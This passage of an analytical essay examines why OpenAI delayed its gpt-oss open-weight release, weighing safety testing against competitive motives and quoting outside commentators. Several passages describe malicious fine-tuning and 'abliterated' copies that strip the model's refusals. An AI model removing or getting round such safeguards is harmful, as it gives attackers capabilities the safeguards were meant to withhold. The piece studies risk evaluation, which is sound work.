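TroubleshootingBench is the most important item without a firm date, because OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss was below the High capability threshold depended on the model's weakness at debugging. Specialists had to write out the procedures, check them and set a human baseline. A company with money and a list of willing specialists might do this in the 16 working days between the postponement and the launch, but it seems more likely that the work had started earlier. OpenAI used only one of the three questions written for each procedure, perhaps because the schedule was tight or just because specialists' time is expensive.

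The delay strengthened OpenAI's published case on marginal risk because the company could also compare gpt-oss with two newer models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, which it judged competitive with gpt-oss in biology. If OpenAI had launched three weeks earlier, in the week of 14 July, it would probably have compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. The altered gpt-oss beat that model on both debugging tests, and OpenAI would have had to argue that this was not a significant advance.

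### Gaps in the record

OpenAI has not reported changing the weights during the delay, but it may have done so. Wallace and colleagues altered a near-final checkpoint, so OpenAI trained the model further after saving that copy. If the weights were final by 11 July, the researchers had probably started working on the checkpoint before then, which would fit the dates of SecureBio's tests. Otherwise, OpenAI continued training during the delay.

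The further training seems to have achieved little. The researchers write that the checkpoint had similar capabilities to the final model, so OpenAI is unlikely to have used the extra weeks to produce a much stronger model, unless it saved the checkpoint late in July.

There is also no sign of a test result that would have stopped the release or that led OpenAI to correct the model. Every published result on the High threshold supports releasing it. But developers usually publish their documentation after deciding to release, so a bad early result might not appear there if OpenAI later fixed the problem.

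The most informative missing date is when the Safety Advisory Group made its decision. METR reports that its recommendations went to this group as well as to the researchers, so the group could have known which ones were outstanding. Altman's explanation would be close to complete if the group asked for more work in early July, but hard to believe if the group had already cleared the model by then.

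OpenAI released gpt-oss without estimating the cost of the fine-tuning or doing best-of-N runs on the debugging tests, though both would have been useful and look feasible within a few more weeks. It evidently judged that the results would not change its decision.

### The rival explanations against this record

Altman cannot have had the comparisons with the new Chinese models in mind on 11 July, because one had only come out that day and the other was two weeks away. So the safety work that outsiders can date to the delay does little to confirm the reason he gave. Further debugging tests or fine-tuning runs would be better evidence, but those have no dates. The record fits his explanation, but it also fits the possibility that OpenAI needed the time for something else and the testers kept working in the meantime.

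The theory that Kimi K2 frightened OpenAI into improving its model fits the evidence less well. It implies that the model was better in August than in July, and the similarity between the checkpoint and the final version is evidence against that. Because of the delay, OpenAI's documents do include Kimi K2, but only in comparisons of biological danger. The general capability tables still compare gpt-oss only with OpenAI's own models.

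Yuchen Jin's rumour that OpenAI found a serious fault just before launch is harder to test. A small repair could explain the difference between the checkpoint and the released weights, but so could the ordinary last stage of training.

Competition may have affected the launch date in other ways. In Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, suggested that OpenAI might want to undercut every cheaper hosted model on price just before GPT-5 took the top of the market. He estimated that gpt-oss would cost at least ten times less to serve than o4-mini. GPT-5 came out two days after gpt-oss, which is consistent with such a plan but also with OpenAI simply having finished its tests.

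Lambert also mentioned a legal risk. American developers face copyright lawsuits, and they cannot "un-release" a model if a court rules against them. Altman never named the "high-risk areas" in his post, so they could have included this risk, but there is no evidence that they did. OpenAI mentioned only safety in its August statements.

Safety and competition could both have played a part. OpenAI may have had unfinished tests in July and also been glad of time to see what its rivals released. Four internal records would help to separate the motives:

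- the date on which OpenAI fixed the final weights, with a description of any later training
- the date of the Safety Advisory Group's review, and any request it made for more work
- the dates of the reviewers' recommendations and of each fine-tuning run
- the planned launch dates for gpt-oss and GPT-5 as they stood in early July

If the final weights date from before 11 July, OpenAI did not upgrade the model to compete better or repair it after that date. Later training would not prove that it did, because OpenAI could have trained the model only to refuse more reliably.

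A more specific statement in July 2025 would also have helped. OpenAI referred only to "high-risk areas", which any safety result published that August would have matched. When it slowed work on its model Astra in August 2026, it named cybersecurity as the concern, which gave outsiders something to look for in the later documentation. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

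### Outside verdicts on the delay

Some of the press approved of the delay at once. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) argued that waiting was "more than worth it" if it prevented failures like those of other companies' products. It mentioned the recent "meltdown" of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and the Google search summaries that had told people to eat rocks and glue. Gizmodo also thought the delay was a sign of caution, and that OpenAI might be avoiding a flawed launch that would damage its credibility.

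The concern about irreversibility in these examples is fair, because Google could correct its search summaries but OpenAI could not correct copies of gpt-oss on other people's machines. But the examples involve embarrassing or offensive answers, while the work OpenAI published in August was mostly about biological weapons and hacking. gpt-oss still had ordinary failures, such as inventing facts.

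The sceptics were louder on Hacker News, in the thread martinald started. A user called Havoc called the delay "pointless security theatre" because people had long known how to strip safeguards from open models. Another, krackers, wrote that no serious engineer would give safety as the reason, and guessed that the model had done worse than Kimi K2. Others suspected that OpenAI was tuning the model for benchmarks at the last minute or avoiding the launch of Grok 4.

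Malicious fine-tuning begins by removing the model's refusals, so the argument about stripped safeguards does not apply to it. That argument would be a good one if OpenAI had spent the time teaching the model to refuse. The users could not have read the paper in July, but OpenAI had said in March that it was studying harmful fine-tuning. Their suspicion about motives was more reasonable, since Altman had given them nothing they could check.

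Few people seem to have expected a long postponement. After Altman declined to give a date, one user in the same discussion reported that odds on the betting site Polymarket implied an 81% chance of an OpenAI open-weight release before September. Traders apparently doubted that the tests would prevent the model's release, though the odds would also be high if they thought it was probably safe.

Opinions of the testing improved once people could read about it. Zvi, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, said of OpenAI, "They delayed for a bit, but they delivered." He thought it was right to judge the altered copies against both an absolute limit and existing open models, "if getting different answers would have meant not releasing". Outsiders cannot verify whether OpenAI would have withheld the model.

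He also quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who credited the company with fine-tuning the model, getting useful outside feedback and disclosing which advice it had declined. But Adler wrote that OpenAI had once committed to testing all its frontier models this rigorously, had not kept the commitment and had later quietly removed it. If he is right, some of what looked like extra care in 2025 was a return to an earlier promise, for one model. The counterargument is that an open release needs this testing more than a hosted one does.

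David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, opposed publishing the weights of frontier models. But he thought OpenAI had done it "as responsibly as possible; a very low bar", because the model seemed unlikely to be much more useful to an attacker than what was already available.

On the day of the release, Lambert gave OpenAI a very strong grade and argued that its earlier fears about open models had been overblown. He thought Meta and the Chinese laboratories had shown that there was no risk, at least for text-only models. If he was right, the three extra weeks of testing gave OpenAI little except reassurance, while American open models were falling behind.

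He argues mostly from the absence of visible harm from earlier models, which is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. He also wrongly expected OpenAI to publish a paper on methods that would stop users from fine-tuning the safety away. Wallace and colleagues instead showed that fine-tuning could remove the model's refusals without harming its abilities. The comparison with other open models does support him, but OpenAI could make most of that comparison only because it had waited.

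Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was more worried about the risk but still favoured the release and thought it would make the world safer on balance. Zvi reports that Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology tests, yet put the chance at about 25% that people would later judge gpt-oss to have met OpenAI's High standard. That is a high chance for a model OpenAI could not withdraw. More weeks of the same written tests would probably not have lowered it much, because those tests cannot measure how much the model helps a novice in a laboratory.

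Zvi thought the release was a huge mistake, for a reason the delay did not address. He feared distillation, in which developers train their own models on another model's outputs. gpt-oss shows its full reasoning text, which would make it easier for Chinese companies to copy OpenAI's methods. He also gave the best counterargument, that nobody would bother distilling the models if they were not good enough. OpenAI's published tests don't cover this risk, and the Preparedness Framework did not require them to, because it deals with severe harm rather than lost advantage.

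The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, later objected in *Can open weight models ever be safe* that developers alone judge whether to publish their weights, with no shared standard to guide them. In the case of gpt-oss, OpenAI chose the tests and decided when it had done enough of them, and the outside reviewers had no say over the release date. The think tank also notes that OpenAI delayed the model for testing and that hundreds of "abliterated" versions, whose weights have been edited to remove refusals, have appeared since. The number of these copies does not show that the tests failed, because OpenAI had assumed that people would make them.
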